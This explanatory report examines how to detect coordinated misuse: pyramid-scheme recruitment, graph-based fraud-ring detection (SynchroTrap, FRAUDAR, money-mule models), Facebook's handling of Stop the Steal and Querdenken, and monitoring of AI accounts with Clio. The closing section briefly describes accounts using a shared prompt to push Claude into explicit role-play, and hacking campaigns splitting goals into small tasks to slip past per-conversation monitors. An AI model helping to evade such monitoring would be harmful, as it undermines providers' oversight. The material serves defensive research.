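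The second wave began around the end of 2008, soon after four people from the same small part of Billings had joined. All four later earned large sums, and they may have started the wave, but the recession could also have caused it. The records don't show who recruited whom, so the study can't determine the cause.

Few members who lost money complained. Montana received 75 complaints, about one for every 47 people who lost money. Members who have recruited friends and relatives may feel guilty, and others are ashamed or still hope to earn their money back. Kentucky opened an investigation with only about a dozen complaints, after seeing that Montana and North Dakota had acted. Vander Nat estimated that people across the country had lost at least $169 million by early 2013, when the FTC moved to shut the company down.

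The people at the top of a pyramid scheme stay active longer than those below them. Forsage's creators later launched another contract, xGold, and about 97.5% of the addresses that used it on Ethereum had also used Forsage. Three of Forsage's ten biggest winners held 22% of xGold's net profits. Regulators in the Philippines had ordered Forsage to stop, but it replied that it was outside their jurisdiction.

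Kell and colleagues suggest that currency exchanges could block the addresses that earn the most. This would affect far fewer people than a ban on all users and make it harder for the winners to turn their ether into ordinary money. But an investigator at a large exchange told them it would be unfair to hold a user's funds without a request from law enforcement or a court. A successful recruiter may not have broken any law that the exchange can identify, and the exchange could be wrong about who controls an address.

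### Applying this to AI misuse

An AI company that bans the recruits in a network may mostly be banning people who were about to leave. If an AI network loses members as fast as Fortune Hi-Tech did, a list of suspicious accounts would be badly out of date within a year. The company could instead look for accounts that stay active while others in the network come and go, such as those used to write new lessons or recruiting scripts for each wave of recruits. An honest teacher's account would look similar, so the company would still need evidence of harm. It also shouldn't wait for complaints, because recruits who have lost money rarely complain.

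As in the BurnLounge case, one person's conduct may reveal little. Payments could reveal more, but an AI company normally sees only those for its own service. Kell and colleagues had a public ledger, and Montana's officials had legal powers. An AI company has neither, so it has to rely on what users put into their chats, such as the debt records from Poipet, or on help from banks, payment companies and regulators.

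The random-recruitment model doesn't fit a paid course whose seller finds all the students. If one person sells lessons to 999 students, the seller has 999 recruits and the students have none. The students can still earn money because their income comes from outside buyers or advertisers, not from newer students. The losses in Montana and on Forsage are a reason to distrust the earnings that courses such as AI ModelForge advertise, but we can't use them to estimate what a typical student makes.

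A course like this could also pass the Koscot test while doing great harm. The test protects people who pay to join, so it depends on whether their rewards come from real sales. Selling sexual images of a woman without her consent is still a real sale. The harm to her would remain even if every student made a profit, so courts and AI companies would need other rules to deal with it.

Investigators who follow the payments may also find someone other than the organiser. The biggest winner in Montana was a recruit in Billings who had paid the same $299 as everyone else. A recruit like this may have brought in hundreds of others without designing any part of the scheme. The company's founders don't appear in the state's list of recruits. The settlement banned the founders from multi-level marketing for life, and a court separately allowed lawsuits to recover money from the most highly paid participants.

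## How fraud-ring detection finds accounts that act together

Montana's officials needed a legal settlement to see Fortune Hi-Tech's membership and payment records. Banks, payment companies and social networks already hold similar records about their own users, and for more than a decade they have searched them for fraud rings. A fraud ring is a set of accounts that act together to defraud, often under one operator's control. These searches can find a ring even when each account looks ordinary on its own, and an AI company facing a recruitment network needs to do the same. But most of the searches work only if the accounts share something unusual, and independent recruits share much less than one operator's accounts do.

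### Drawing accounts as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. An account graph has a node for each account and each thing that accounts can use or act on, such as a phone, a payment card, a postal address or a web page. If two accounts have paid with the same card, both link to that card's node, even if their holders have never exchanged a message.

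*Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) describes a system in use at a large online payment platform and divides the links between accounts into hard and soft. Phone numbers, payment cards, bank accounts and national identity numbers make hard links, because two accounts that share one probably belong to the same person. Devices, browser cookies and network addresses make soft links, which are weaker evidence because strangers in a café may share a connection. Careful fraudsters avoid hard links, so a search that uses only hard links misses many of these fraudsters.

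Liu's system first merges all accounts joined by hard links, then uses soft links to look for groups among the merged accounts. Using 90 days of records, it reduced 25 million accounts to 7.7 million merged ones. Its groups contained about twice as many of the known fraudulent accounts as hard links alone had found. Liu says precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fraudulent, stayed high, but gives no figure.

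Merging works well for one operator with many accounts, but it could mislead an investigator about recruits. If 400 recruits gave the organiser's bank account as their own, the system would treat them as one person. Liu acknowledges that relatives often share a phone number, which is a milder form of this problem.

### SynchroTrap and actions that coincide

A different approach is to look at what accounts do and when. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, which Facebook ran on both Facebook and Instagram. They reasoned that attackers have to economise. An attacker rents or hijacks a limited number of machines and runs many accounts from each, and customers who buy likes or followers set deadlines. The accounts therefore tend to act on the same targets, or from the same network addresses,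 at about the same time. SynchroTrap searches for such accounts in five steps:

1. It records each action as an account, a time and an object that the attacker would find costly to vary, such as a network address or the page receiving the likes.
2. It counts two accounts' actions as a match if they involve the same object and happen within a set period, for instance an hour.
3. It scores each pair of accounts over a longer period, such as a week, by dividing their matched actions by all their distinct actions.
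4. It links the pairs that score above a threshold.
5. It treats each connected group of linked accounts as a possible campaign, and discards groups below 200 accounts.

Suppose two accounts each upload ten photos from one network address, and eight of the uploads match. Their score is:

8 ÷ (10 + 10 − 8) ≈ 0.67

Two accounts can be grouped together without resembling each other, because each may resemble a third. This helps link the accounts in a large campaign, but it could also pull in an innocent user. Facebook's security team chose the 200-account minimum because almost everyone in larger groups turned out to be malicious.

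In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns and more than two million accounts:

| Activity | What the accounts had in common | Campaigns | Accounts | Precision in checked samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Facebook pages | Page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | Account followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing Facebook apps | App | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | Network address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
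| Logging in | Network address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

Facebook already had defences covering page likes, Instagram follows and logins, but they had missed about 87% of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught in those areas. Nobody knew how many accounts SynchroTrap missed, because the security team checked only those SynchroTrap had flagged.

Many of the accounts SynchroTrap found had real owners. Among the reviewed accounts that installed malicious apps, attackers had taken over 43% with malware and 21% by tricking the owners, while 29% were fake. SynchroTrap could find the hijacked accounts because one attacker was controlling their actions, so a real name and a real history do not protect an account from this kind of detection.

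An attacker can try to escape detection by spreading the work over more time or more machines. Cao and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the number of accounts that could then work on one object undetected. But with one-hour matching periods and a week of data, their formula gives about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, so the limit offers no practical protection. They argue more convincingly that spreading the work costs money and makes it harder to meet a customer's deadline. But an organiser with independent recruits can spread the work at no extra cost, because the recruits have their own connections and work when they have time.

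### FRAUDAR and unusually dense blocks

FRAUDAR takes no account of time. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, designed it for graphs that link users to the accounts they follow or the products they review. Anyone who sells followers has to create a great many links between the accounts they control and their customers, which leaves a dense block in the graph. In its simplest form, the density of a group is:

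density = number of links ÷ number of nodes

FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and removes the node that contributes least to its density, usually one with very few links. It recalculates the density and repeats this until no nodes are left. It then reports the nodes that remained when the density was highest. This shortcut avoids trying every possible group, which would take far too long in a large graph. Hooi and colleagues proved that it always finds a group at least half as dense as the densest one.

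In a test on a 2009 copy of Twitter's network, with 41.7 million users and 1.47 billion follows, FRAUDAR found a block of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, in which 68% of all possible links existed. On average, each of these followers followed about 2,900 of the accounts in the block, while the average Twitter user followed about 35 accounts in total.

The researchers then judged a sample by hand, using profiles and tweets, without knowing which accounts FRAUDAR had picked. They classed 57% of the sampled followers and 40% of the accounts being followed as fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 25% of other accounts with similar numbers of followers and 12% of random accounts. Among the sampled followers, 41% had tweeted adverts for follower-selling services. Banning the whole block would still have removed many accounts with no visible sign of fraud, some of which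 may have been innocent.

### Why fifty recruits look sparse

An invented example shows what happens to the density measure when the accounts belong to different people. Suppose one operator runs 50 accounts and uses each of them on the same ten devices. Every account then has ten links, which makes 500 links among 60 nodes. Fifty recruits who each use their own device produce only 50 links among 100 nodes. If they all signed up with the same referral code, that adds 50 links and one node:

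| Group | Links | Nodes | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 accounts sharing ten devices | 500 | 60 | 8.3 |
| 50 recruits, each on their own device | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| The same recruits with one shared referral code | 100 | 101 | 1.0 |

The code doubles the recruits' density but leaves it far below the operator's. Recruiting more people hardly changes the density, because 5,000 recruits with one code would have 10,000 links among 10,001 nodes, or about one link per node.

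In a similar case on the Chinese social network Weibo, a campaign used 3 million fake accounts to follow only 20 targets. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that only about 3 in a million possible links within the group existed, close to the level for legitimate users. By FRAUDAR's simple measure, the group could not have scored above 20 even if every account had followed every target, while the Twitter block scored about 1,400.

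More shared records would help. If the 50 recruits had five things in common, say a referral code, a payout account and three prompt templates, they would have 250 links to those five items. FRAUDAR would remove the private devices first, because each has a single link, and the density of what remained would be:

250 ÷ 55 ≈ 4.5

But many innocent people also share things. If 100,000 students all used the same five public templates for their coursework, there would be 500,000 links among 100,005 nodes, a density of 5.0, and the students would look more suspicious than the recruits. Similar behaviour among innocent users is called benign coordination, and it is why popular items have to count for less.

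FRAUDAR gives each link a weight that shrinks as the item becomes more popular:

weight = 1 ÷ ln(number of users + 5)

A link to an item with 50 users has a weight of 0.25, and one to an item with 100,000 users has a weight of 0.087. With these weights, the recruits' density falls to 1.1 and the students' to 0.43, so the recruits correctly rank as the denser group. Hooi and colleagues base the weight on the item's popularity and ignore the account's activity, because otherwise a fraudster could look less suspicious by following many celebrities.

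The adjustment also partly hides large recruitment networks. If all 8,000 of CreatorCore's subscribers had used one referral code, each link to it would count for less than half as much as a link to a code with 50 users. Any formula based only on popularity will give an organiser's referral code and a textbook the same weight if the same number of accounts use them.

Recent work has made these searches much faster, but they still need a dense block. Jiang, Yao and colleagues (2025) worked on *Dupin* with Grab, a payment and food-delivery company in Southeast Asia. In Grab's data, popular products attracted large, sparse groups of buyers, while customers and merchants who colluded to abuse coupons formed small, dense ones. *Dupin* can use FRAUDAR's measure, among others, but removes many nodes at once and divides the work among processors. On graphs with billions of links, earlier parallel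 methods often took more than 1,000 seconds and prevented about 45% of the fraudulent transactions. *Dupin* was fast enough to prevent up to 94.5%. Even a faster search could miss recruits who form a sparse group, though, and FRAUDAR has also done poorly in a test on AI chat traffic.

### People who act for someone else

Some sellers of likes and follows on social networks pay real people to do the work. These workers' accounts look so much like normal ones that *CrowdTarget* (Song, Lee and Kim, 2015) searches instead for the posts, pages and web addresses they promote. An AI company could try the same with recruits, who may have nothing in common except the website where they send customers. The company would need to find the address in their prompts or get it from an outside source.

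Timing is less useful for detecting real users who trade follows. *DECIFE* (2021) describes Twitter users who followed strangers to earn credits, which they could exchange for followers of their own. Unlike fake accounts, they did not act in unison, and they also followed accounts that reflected their real interests.

Even some sellers with large stocks of accounts have learned to imitate this. *Combating Fraud in Online Social Networks* (2015) describes a test on 3,670 accounts from six "like farms", which sell Facebook likes, and 1,408 ordinary users. The researchers grouped accounts by the pages they had liked, much as Facebook's own tools did. This method clearly separated one crude farm from the ordinary users, but it caused false alarms with others and was less accurate for stealthy farms that also liked popular pages. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017)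 reports that analysing the accounts' posts worked much better on the stealthy farms.

Money mules are the closest equivalent to AI recruits that researchers have tested. A money mule is a bank customer who receives criminal money and forwards it or withdraws it as cash. Recruiters find mules through job adverts, relationships or messages that promise a commission, and some mules never learn what their account was used for. Like an AI recruit, a mule is a real person who does a small part of the work from a real account. Research on mule accounts is still limited, according to *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026).

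Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, used five years of Indian banking records released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub. Of the 94,063 usable accounts, banks had confirmed 2,488 as mules. The researchers built a graph that linked each account to its transactions, its customer's address and postal code, its branch, and the people or businesses it exchanged money with. A neural network scored each account using records up to three links away. For known mules, the researchers withheld all records from the day the bank flagged the account onward, so that the model couldn't learn from the investigation.

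In a test on 14,110 accounts, including 373 mules, the graph model found 337 mules and raised 68 false alarms, giving a recall of 90%, a precision of 83% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The researchers compared it with three standard models that had each account's own history but no information about its neighbours. The best of these by overall balance, LightGBM, found 222 mules. Another, XGBoost, found 236 but raised more false alarms than the graph model.

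The links did not help find the most obvious mules. Of the 100 accounts that XGBoost ranked as most suspicious, 99 were mules, compared with 92 for the graph model. But among the top 500, the graph model found about 340 mules and XGBoost found 281. A bank with time to review only 100 accounts would do better without the graph. The extra mules that the graph model found lower down the list are more like the recruits that account-based monitoring misses, because their own histories showed weaker signs of fraud.

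The links may not explain the whole gap between the graph model and the others. When Ahmad and Deodhar changed how many neighbouring records the graph model could sample, its results moved by about as much as that gap. They also cut off innocent accounts' histories one day before the last transaction but used a different rule for mules, and the model may have picked up on the difference. They had to treat every unconfirmed account as innocent, so if the banks had missed a ring, the model learned to treat rings like it as normal.

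An AI company would also have far fewer recruits to find. About one in 38 accounts in the Indian data was a mule, compared with one in 25,000 in the earlier example of 400 recruits. A monitor with the mule detector's accuracy would find about 361 of those recruits and wrongly flag about 50,000 of the 10 million other users:

361 ÷ 50,361 ≈ 0.7%

That is better than the 0.2% from low-threshold monitoring, but still far too low to act on.

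### Records that would connect recruits

Banks have an advantage over AI companies because a mule has to move money, and the bank records where it went. A recruit can copy text from a chatbot into another service without the AI company having a record of where it went, so the company would need other records that connect recruits to an organiser.

Referral records show who invited whom, so they can point to a recruiter, whereas a list of accounts with the same code suggests a group. Liu found star-shaped groups on the payment platform, with one central account connected to many others through shared cookies, and considers this shape typical of money-mule recruitment. But a teacher who invites many students would also produce a star, and in a network like LSSC the person in the middle might be another victim.

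Payment records are harder to explain away, particularly if many recruits send part of their income to one person. An AI company would have to get these records from other businesses, and asking about one suspected organiser would be easier than obtaining all of those businesses' records.

An AI company could adapt SynchroTrap to find copied templates in its own logs, counting two accounts as matched if they used the same unusual template on the same day. A one-day period would suit recruits with different working hours better than a one-hour period, but it would also match more innocent people. The company would also have to allow for small changes in wording, since recruits often fill in their own names and products.

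These records are not independent. Anyone who takes a course, including an honest student, may receive its referral code, templates and software link all at once. Five matches may therefore show only that someone took the course, which one match already suggested.

### The privacy cost of more links

A company can't know in advance which accounts belong to recruits, so it has to collect any new kind of link for every account. In the example, it would compare the devices, payments or prompts of 10 million people to look for 400. Prompts are especially sensitive because people ask chatbots about their health, their jobs and their marriages.

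Sharing records between companies would reveal more links but also spread personal data further. Many banks keep their records separate, so researchers often cannot build a full graph of transactions, according to *Detection, Attribution, Narration*. India's national cybercrime centre, by contrast, has circulated details of more than two million suspected mule accounts to participating institutions, according to Ahmad and Deodhar. That may stop some stolen money, but people tricked into acting as mules could face the same lasting exclusion from banking as workers from scam compounds.

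*Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a system that lets banks share less data. It turns details of a customer's device, such as its model, browser and screen resolution, into a keyed hash, a scrambled code that others cannot reproduce without a secret key. Banks share only these codes and how many transactions from each device turned out to be fraudulent or legitimate. This worked as well as one bank holding everyone's history. But most of a ring's activity took place before any bank had confirmed the fraud, so faster confirmation would have helped more than better identifiers.

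Hashing would be less useful for detecting recruits because each new recruit brings a new device. A company could hash a template or a referral code, but changing a single word in the template would produce a different hash. Hashing also doesn't prevent mistakes, and if one bank wrongly records a device as fraudulent, the error can affect the device's owner at every other bank that uses the system.

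People who share computers face a higher risk of such errors. Liu mentions internet cafés and workplaces where fraudsters and honest customers use the same devices and are hard to tell apart. The payment platform therefore sends suspicious groups to human analysts instead of closing accounts automatically. An analyst can at least ask whether a group is a fraud ring or real people with a common cause, such as members of a political movement. Liu also recommends letting users challenge decisions and checking whether the system affects some groups of people more than others.

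An AI company can more easily justify searching for the templates from one harmful course than keeping a permanent graph of all its users. The search still has to scan innocent people's prompts, but the company can discard everything that doesn't match. If it does store links, it could probably delete them after several months with little loss in detection, since SynchroTrap worked with about a week of activity at a time and Liu's system halves a link's weight roughly every 69 days.

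## When the accounts are real: Facebook and harmful movements

Members of a political movement can look much like a fraud ring because they repeat one another's slogans, share the same links and often act on the same day. But each account belongs to a real person, and much of what that person posts is lawful opinion. Facebook faced this problem after the US presidential election of 3 November 2020, when supporters of Donald Trump used the platform to organise under the slogan "Stop the Steal" and spread the false claim that he had won.

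Early in 2021, a Facebook task force wrote an internal report, *Stop the Steal and Patriot Party*, on what had gone wrong. BuzzFeed News published the text after Facebook restricted employees' access to it. Facebook responded that the report was one team's work and not a definitive account, but the task force had data that outside investigators rarely see, including who had invited whom and who ran each group.

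### Judging groups one at a time

The first Stop the Steal group appeared on election night, and Facebook removed it on 5 November because its comments contained so much hate and incitement. By then it had more than 360,000 members, and tens of thousands were joining every hour, according to Michigan Public (2021). Its supporters moved to other groups. BuzzFeed News' *Hindsight Is 20/20* found that 66 Stop the Steal groups were still active on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol.

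Most individual posts and comments did not break Facebook's rules, and staff could remove a group or page only after it passed a threshold of violations. If the threshold were five, 66 groups with four violations each would all stay up, despite having 264 violations between them. Facebook had also classified "Stop the Steal" differently from a related slogan, "Storm the Capitol", so staff could not combine violations across the two.

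Facebook staff found that nearly 43% of Stop the Steal groups had at least five items that the company classed as violence or incitement, compared with 0.89% of all civic groups. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a large, busy group will reach five items sooner than a quiet one.

### The heavy inviters

About 67% of the people who joined Stop the Steal groups came through an invitation. A tiny minority, 0.3% of inviters, accounted for 30% of the invitations, and each had invited more than 500 people. On average, each sent far more invitations than other inviters did:

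(30 ÷ 0.3) ÷ (70 ÷ 99.7) ≈ 142 times as many

If people accepted these invitations as often as any others, the heavy inviters directly brought in about a fifth of the members:

67% × 30% ≈ 20%

According to the leaked text, invitations from all users together brought in 67% of the members. BuzzFeed's news story credits that whole share to the 137 heavy inviters in the largest group. Of those 137 people, 88 also ran other Stop the Steal groups, so they could quickly fill a new group when Facebook removed an old one. Many behaved like spammers. For 73% of them, other users had rejected more than half of their friend requests, and 125 had probably hidden where they lived.

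Still, a third of members joined without an invitation, and 82% of inviters invited fewer than ten people. The task force also mapped the 6,450 users who posted most about the stolen-election claim and found that 4,025 had direct contact with one another. But people who post constantly about the same crisis often reply to each other, so this does not show that anyone was directing them. The task force found it hard to prove coordination across hundreds of groups because ordinary users had adopted and promoted the slogan themselves.

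### A rule for real people

Facebook's main rule against networks prohibits coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together to mislead people using false identities. The rule applies whatever the accounts post, and Facebook used it against the MEK-linked accounts in Albania. It was of little use against Stop the Steal because most of the people running the groups were using their real identities. The task force wrote that Facebook had "little policy around coordinated authentic harm."

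In September 2021, Facebook announced a policy on what it called coordinated social harm. *Removing New Types of Harmful Networks* (Gleicher, 2021) defines this as mostly authentic users organising to systematically break Facebook's rules and cause harm on or off the platform. Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, had in mind tightly organised groups whose members amplify one another's violations. Facebook could disable the accounts, pages and groups at the core of such a network, or reduce their reach.

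The announcement does not specify how many violations are enough, or how Facebook decides that a group is tightly organised. A senior security official gave more detail to The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Fox Business as *Facebook increasingly suppresses political movements it deems dangerous*. The official said Facebook would act only on compelling evidence that a movement came from close-knit circles of users who had links to violence or other real-world harm and were committed to breaking the rules. This standard is demanding, but users cannot hold Facebook to it because it comes from an unnamed official's interview.

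The policy on coordinated social harm also left a gap because it required repeated violations, while most of the posts that had worried the task force did not break the rules. A month later, Facebook's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) closed the gap for one type of abuse. Facebook would now remove coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, such as government dissidents, even if each message was acceptable by itself.

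### Querdenken

Facebook first used the new policy against Querdenken (roughly, "lateral thinking"), a loose German coalition of vaccine opponents, conspiracy theorists and some far-right extremists that opposed COVID-19 restrictions. Members had attacked police officers and journalists at several protests, according to DW's *Facebook deletes accounts of German anti-lockdown group*. On 16 September 2021, ten days before Germany's federal election, Facebook removed nearly 150 accounts, pages and groups and blocked links to the network's websites, but it did not ban all Querdenken content. Gleicher said the people behind the removed accounts, pages and groups had used real and duplicate accounts to spread health misinformation, hate speech and incitement to violence.

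Facebook had been secretly experimenting since April with cutting off new recruits to the Querdenken movement. It ranked Querdenken posts lower in people's feeds and stopped many users from receiving notifications about them. But the company accepted that Querdenken as a whole did not chronically break its rules, so the experiment probably affected many people who had broken none.

The Associated Press reviewed the September removals in an article carried by Japan Today. Facebook at first declined to give examples of what it had removed, then released four posts, which were not very different from others still on the site. Reset, a non-profit that had been monitoring the accounts, found that many of the deleted comments came from people arguing against Querdenken. Those comments probably disappeared because they were on pages that Facebook took down.

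### What became of the policy

For a while, Facebook's owner, Meta, kept acting against networks of real users, which it called by similar names. In April 2022 it removed a "coordinated violative network" of about 400 accounts, pages and groups in the Philippines, whose operators claimed to have brought down news organisations' websites. They relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts, according to Rappler (2022). That August, Meta (2022) reported removing "coordinated violating networks" in Greece, India and South Africa.

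By 2026 the term "coordinated social harm" had disappeared from Meta's main lists of threats. Meta's *Security* page lists coordinated inauthentic behaviour, cyber espionage, brigading (coordinated harassment) and mass reporting (misusing complaint tools to get others' posts removed). Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) covers five areas, none of which is coordinated social harm.

Meta can still act against networks of real users under its general policy on accounts, *Account Integrity*. The policy allows Meta to restrict or disable accounts that coordinate within a network that persistently or egregiously breaks its rules. Meta can also act on "close linkage" with a network that violates or evades them. Neither clause requires a false identity. The close-linkage clause seems broader than the 2021 policy, which targeted a network's core, because it could also cover followers.

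| Rule | Does it require false identities? | Does it require other violations? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Yes | No |
| Coordinated social harm (2021) | No | Yes, repeated and organised |
| Coordinated mass harassment (2021) | No | No, but the target must be at heightened risk |
| Network clauses in *Account Integrity* | No | Yes, by the network |

The network clauses also depend on Meta's other rules and how strictly it enforces them, because a network cannot repeatedly break a rule that Meta has dropped. In January 2025, Meta announced sweeping changes to those rules. *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, estimates that Meta could stop enforcement in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement.

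### Does acting on the network work?

The main argument for treating a movement as a network is that its members' actions add up. The task force accepted that one person may question an election result, but believed that a movement repeating the claim could damage democracy. But any large protest is also more powerful than one protester, so a company needs evidence of a specific harm, such as violence, as well as evidence that many people are saying the same thing.

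Organisers can also continue their work after Facebook removes their group. Kylie Jane Kremer started the first Stop the Steal group. After Facebook removed it, she and her mother went on a national bus tour and used the removal as a rallying cry.

Facebook tried a different approach with the Patriot Party, an attempt to found a new pro-Trump party. When it removed a group, it also slowed the growth of other groups that many of the former members joined. It temporarily limited what the users who invited or posted the most could do. The Patriot Party stayed much smaller than Stop the Steal, and the task force gave these measures much of the credit.

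Facebook's actions against the Patriot Party may have helped, but the company had no similar movement that it had left alone for comparison. The Patriot Party also had fewer celebrities behind it, and it overlapped little with the Stop the Steal network. Only 6.5% of the members of the Patriot Party groups that Facebook acted on had belonged to a Stop the Steal group it had acted on, and the two movements shared three of roughly 1,000 administrators. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* identified 51 Patriot Party groups, about a third of which predated the election. The task force thought that removing Stop the Steal groups might have helped the Patriot Party by weakening a rival.

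### Guilt by association and secret evidence

Punishing a network can mean punishing people for what others did. Larry Glenn, the treasurer of a US Patriot Party organisation, said his colleagues had deleted posts after Facebook warned them, but Facebook removed their group anyway. Amélie Heldt argues in Verfassungsblog's *Facebook suspends accounts of German Covid-19-deniers* (2021) that, by the standards German law applies to the state, each person punished would need to have done something to support the network. Facebook is a private company, but Heldt thinks its size justifies holding it to stricter standards than most businesses.

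Heldt also objects that coordinated social harm did not exist as a category until Facebook used it against Querdenken. But she acknowledges that the network had already broken older rules, and that removing a limited number of accounts was fairly proportionate.

The power to remove movements could also be misused politically, and it can alarm people on both the left and the right. Critics disagreed about Facebook's motive. Simon Hegelich, a political scientist in Munich, said Facebook was intervening in German politics on one of the election's biggest issues. Reset thought the removals were too modest and that Facebook wanted to impress policymakers before the vote. The year before, The Intercept (2020) had objected to Facebook's removal of antifascist pages, arguing that Facebook was equating disruptive protest with neo-Nazi murders.

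Outsiders cannot settle these disputes without the evidence. Four sample posts can show that someone broke a rule, but not that 150 accounts, pages and groups were working together. The evidence for that may include private messages and invitation records, which Facebook has good reasons not to publish. But if nobody outside the company can examine it, the public cannot tell a mistaken or politically motivated removal from a justified one.

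### Lighter penalties, limits and appeals

Graded penalties make mistakes less harmful. The task force wanted a range of measures, from slowing a group's growth to removing it, and Meta now does something similar with terrorist groups. It disabled about 2,000 accounts, pages and groups linked to two such groups in Pakistan, then messaged about 130,000 younger users connected to the disabled accounts. The messages explained the connection, warned of possible further penalties and linked to educational material. In a campaign aimed mainly at Germany, the wording depended on how involved each person had been.

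A mistaken warning does less harm than a mistaken ban, although a message linking someone to terrorism could still be frightening. Meta deliberately included people in Pakistan with only slight connections. For these two campaigns, it reports how many people the messages reached but not whether the messages changed anyone's behaviour. The recipients did know what Meta suspected, whereas Querdenken supporters in the April 2021 experiment could not contest their light penalty because they did not know about it.

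Limits on invitations are fairer in one respect, because they apply to everyone regardless of politics. Facebook had once allowed 2,250 group invitations a day and later cut this to 100. But at the lower limit, the largest group's 137 heavy inviters could together still send:

137 × 100 = 13,700 invitations a day

The task force concluded that the limits had worked only partly. Even if Facebook had blocked every invitation from the heaviest inviters, about 80% of the joins would have come by other routes, though some of those people might never have heard of the groups without those inviters. Facebook's recommendations also helped the groups grow. In one internal test, a researcher set up an account for a fictional conservative mother, and by the fifth day Facebook was recommending groups that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. Employees proposed slowing the spread of all fast-moving posts,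 which would have required no judgement about politics. John Hegeman, who oversaw recommendations in the news feed, objected that most viral content was harmless and that people would visit Facebook less.

The most severe penalties should require strong evidence about the individual. Heavy inviting is not enough, because 49 of the 137 heavy inviters ran no other Stop the Steal group, and a human rights campaign may recruit just as energetically. But a company that penalises organisers only for violations in their own posts will miss the careful ones. Ali Alexander, a prominent Stop the Steal organiser, avoided penalties by choosing his words carefully and using posts that disappeared after a day. Better evidence would be that someone repeatedly created replacements for banned groups, or told members to do things that broke the rules.

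Appeals can correct some of the remaining mistakes, but only if users know what they are accused of. The Wall Street Journal found that Facebook made decisions about movements without public disclosure or a right of appeal. Meta now notifies people when it removes their content and usually explains the violation. It also publishes data on account restrictions, with reasons, for each EU country. Those totals help researchers, but a person appealing an accusation of "close linkage" needs to know which network Meta means and what the alleged link is. If sharing those details would help a real organiser avoid detection, a reviewer who had no part in the original decision could examine them instead.

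### What an AI provider could copy

An AI provider sees people's drafts but not whom they invite or which groups they join, so it would need another company's records to produce figures like Facebook's on people who send many invitations. It would also lack the list of known militia and hate groups that Facebook's task force found useful for judging new movements.

Drafts are also easier to misread than posts, because many are never published. A search for a movement's slogans would also find journalists, researchers and opponents, like the people whose rebuttals Facebook deleted along with Querdenken's pages. What each user asked for would help distinguish these people from the movement's recruiters, as with scam scripts.

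If a provider lets customers share ready-made assistants or prompt files, it can see who made each one and how many accounts use it. A shared assistant or prompt file and its maker are the closest equivalent to a Facebook group and its administrator. The provider could slow the spread of any new shared assistant, whatever its subject, until someone has checked it, much as Facebook slowed the growth of new groups.

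Graded penalties would be the easiest part of Facebook's approach for an AI provider to copy. If 400 accounts were using an organiser's template for a scam, the provider could block the template, tell most of the users why, and ban the template's author and anyone who kept trying to get around the block. A warning would give unwitting recruits a chance to stop, but it would also alert the organiser, so investigators should save their evidence first. The provider should not send on-screen warnings to people who may be working under guard in a scam compound.

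Meta could go further than most providers because it runs both social networks and AI models. Its 2026 threat report describes action against people who persistently tried to make its models produce hacking tools. In principle, Meta could compare what people draft in private with the groups they join and the invitations they send. This could reveal a recruitment network much earlier, but it would require far more intrusive monitoring than Facebook used on Stop the Steal.

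A provider can avoid much of the political difficulty by limiting its network rule to harms with identifiable victims, such as fraud or sexual images made without consent, and publishing the rule before using it. Such a rule would not cover a movement like Stop the Steal, whose posts were mostly permissible. But a company that judged a political movement by its supporters' drafts would face every objection made to Facebook, and would also be acting on text they had not published.

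## An experiment in monitoring many AI accounts together

An AI provider rarely knows who recruited whom, but it can compare what different accounts ask for. Anthropic was already doing this in 2024 with its Clio system, which staff use to examine past conversations. In May 2026, Brown and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon University, described a monitor that compares accounts while people are still using them. The monitor detected more hacking campaigns than one that read one conversation at a time. But each of those campaigns split a single goal into smaller tasks, whereas recruits often do the same small harmful job again and again.

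### What Clio found

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model first writes a short summary of each conversation. Another program turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm sorts the embeddings into clusters, and a model gives each cluster a title and a description. On 19,476 invented chats with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

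When Anthropic uses Clio to study how people use Claude, four measures protect their privacy. The models leave private details out of both the summaries and the cluster descriptions. Clio discards any cluster that comes from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since challenged this protection. When Anthropic searches for misuse, it switches off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and can trace the results to individual accounts, though only a few authorised staff may see the results. Without these changes, Clio might discard a small network, and staff could not identify which accounts to investigate.

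These searches exposed several groups of accounts. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were automated and working together to produce spam, so Anthropic removed them. In another, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt to draw Claude into sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic doesn't usually close an account for a single violation of that kind, but it closed these because they were coordinated. A third search found accounts reselling access to Claude.

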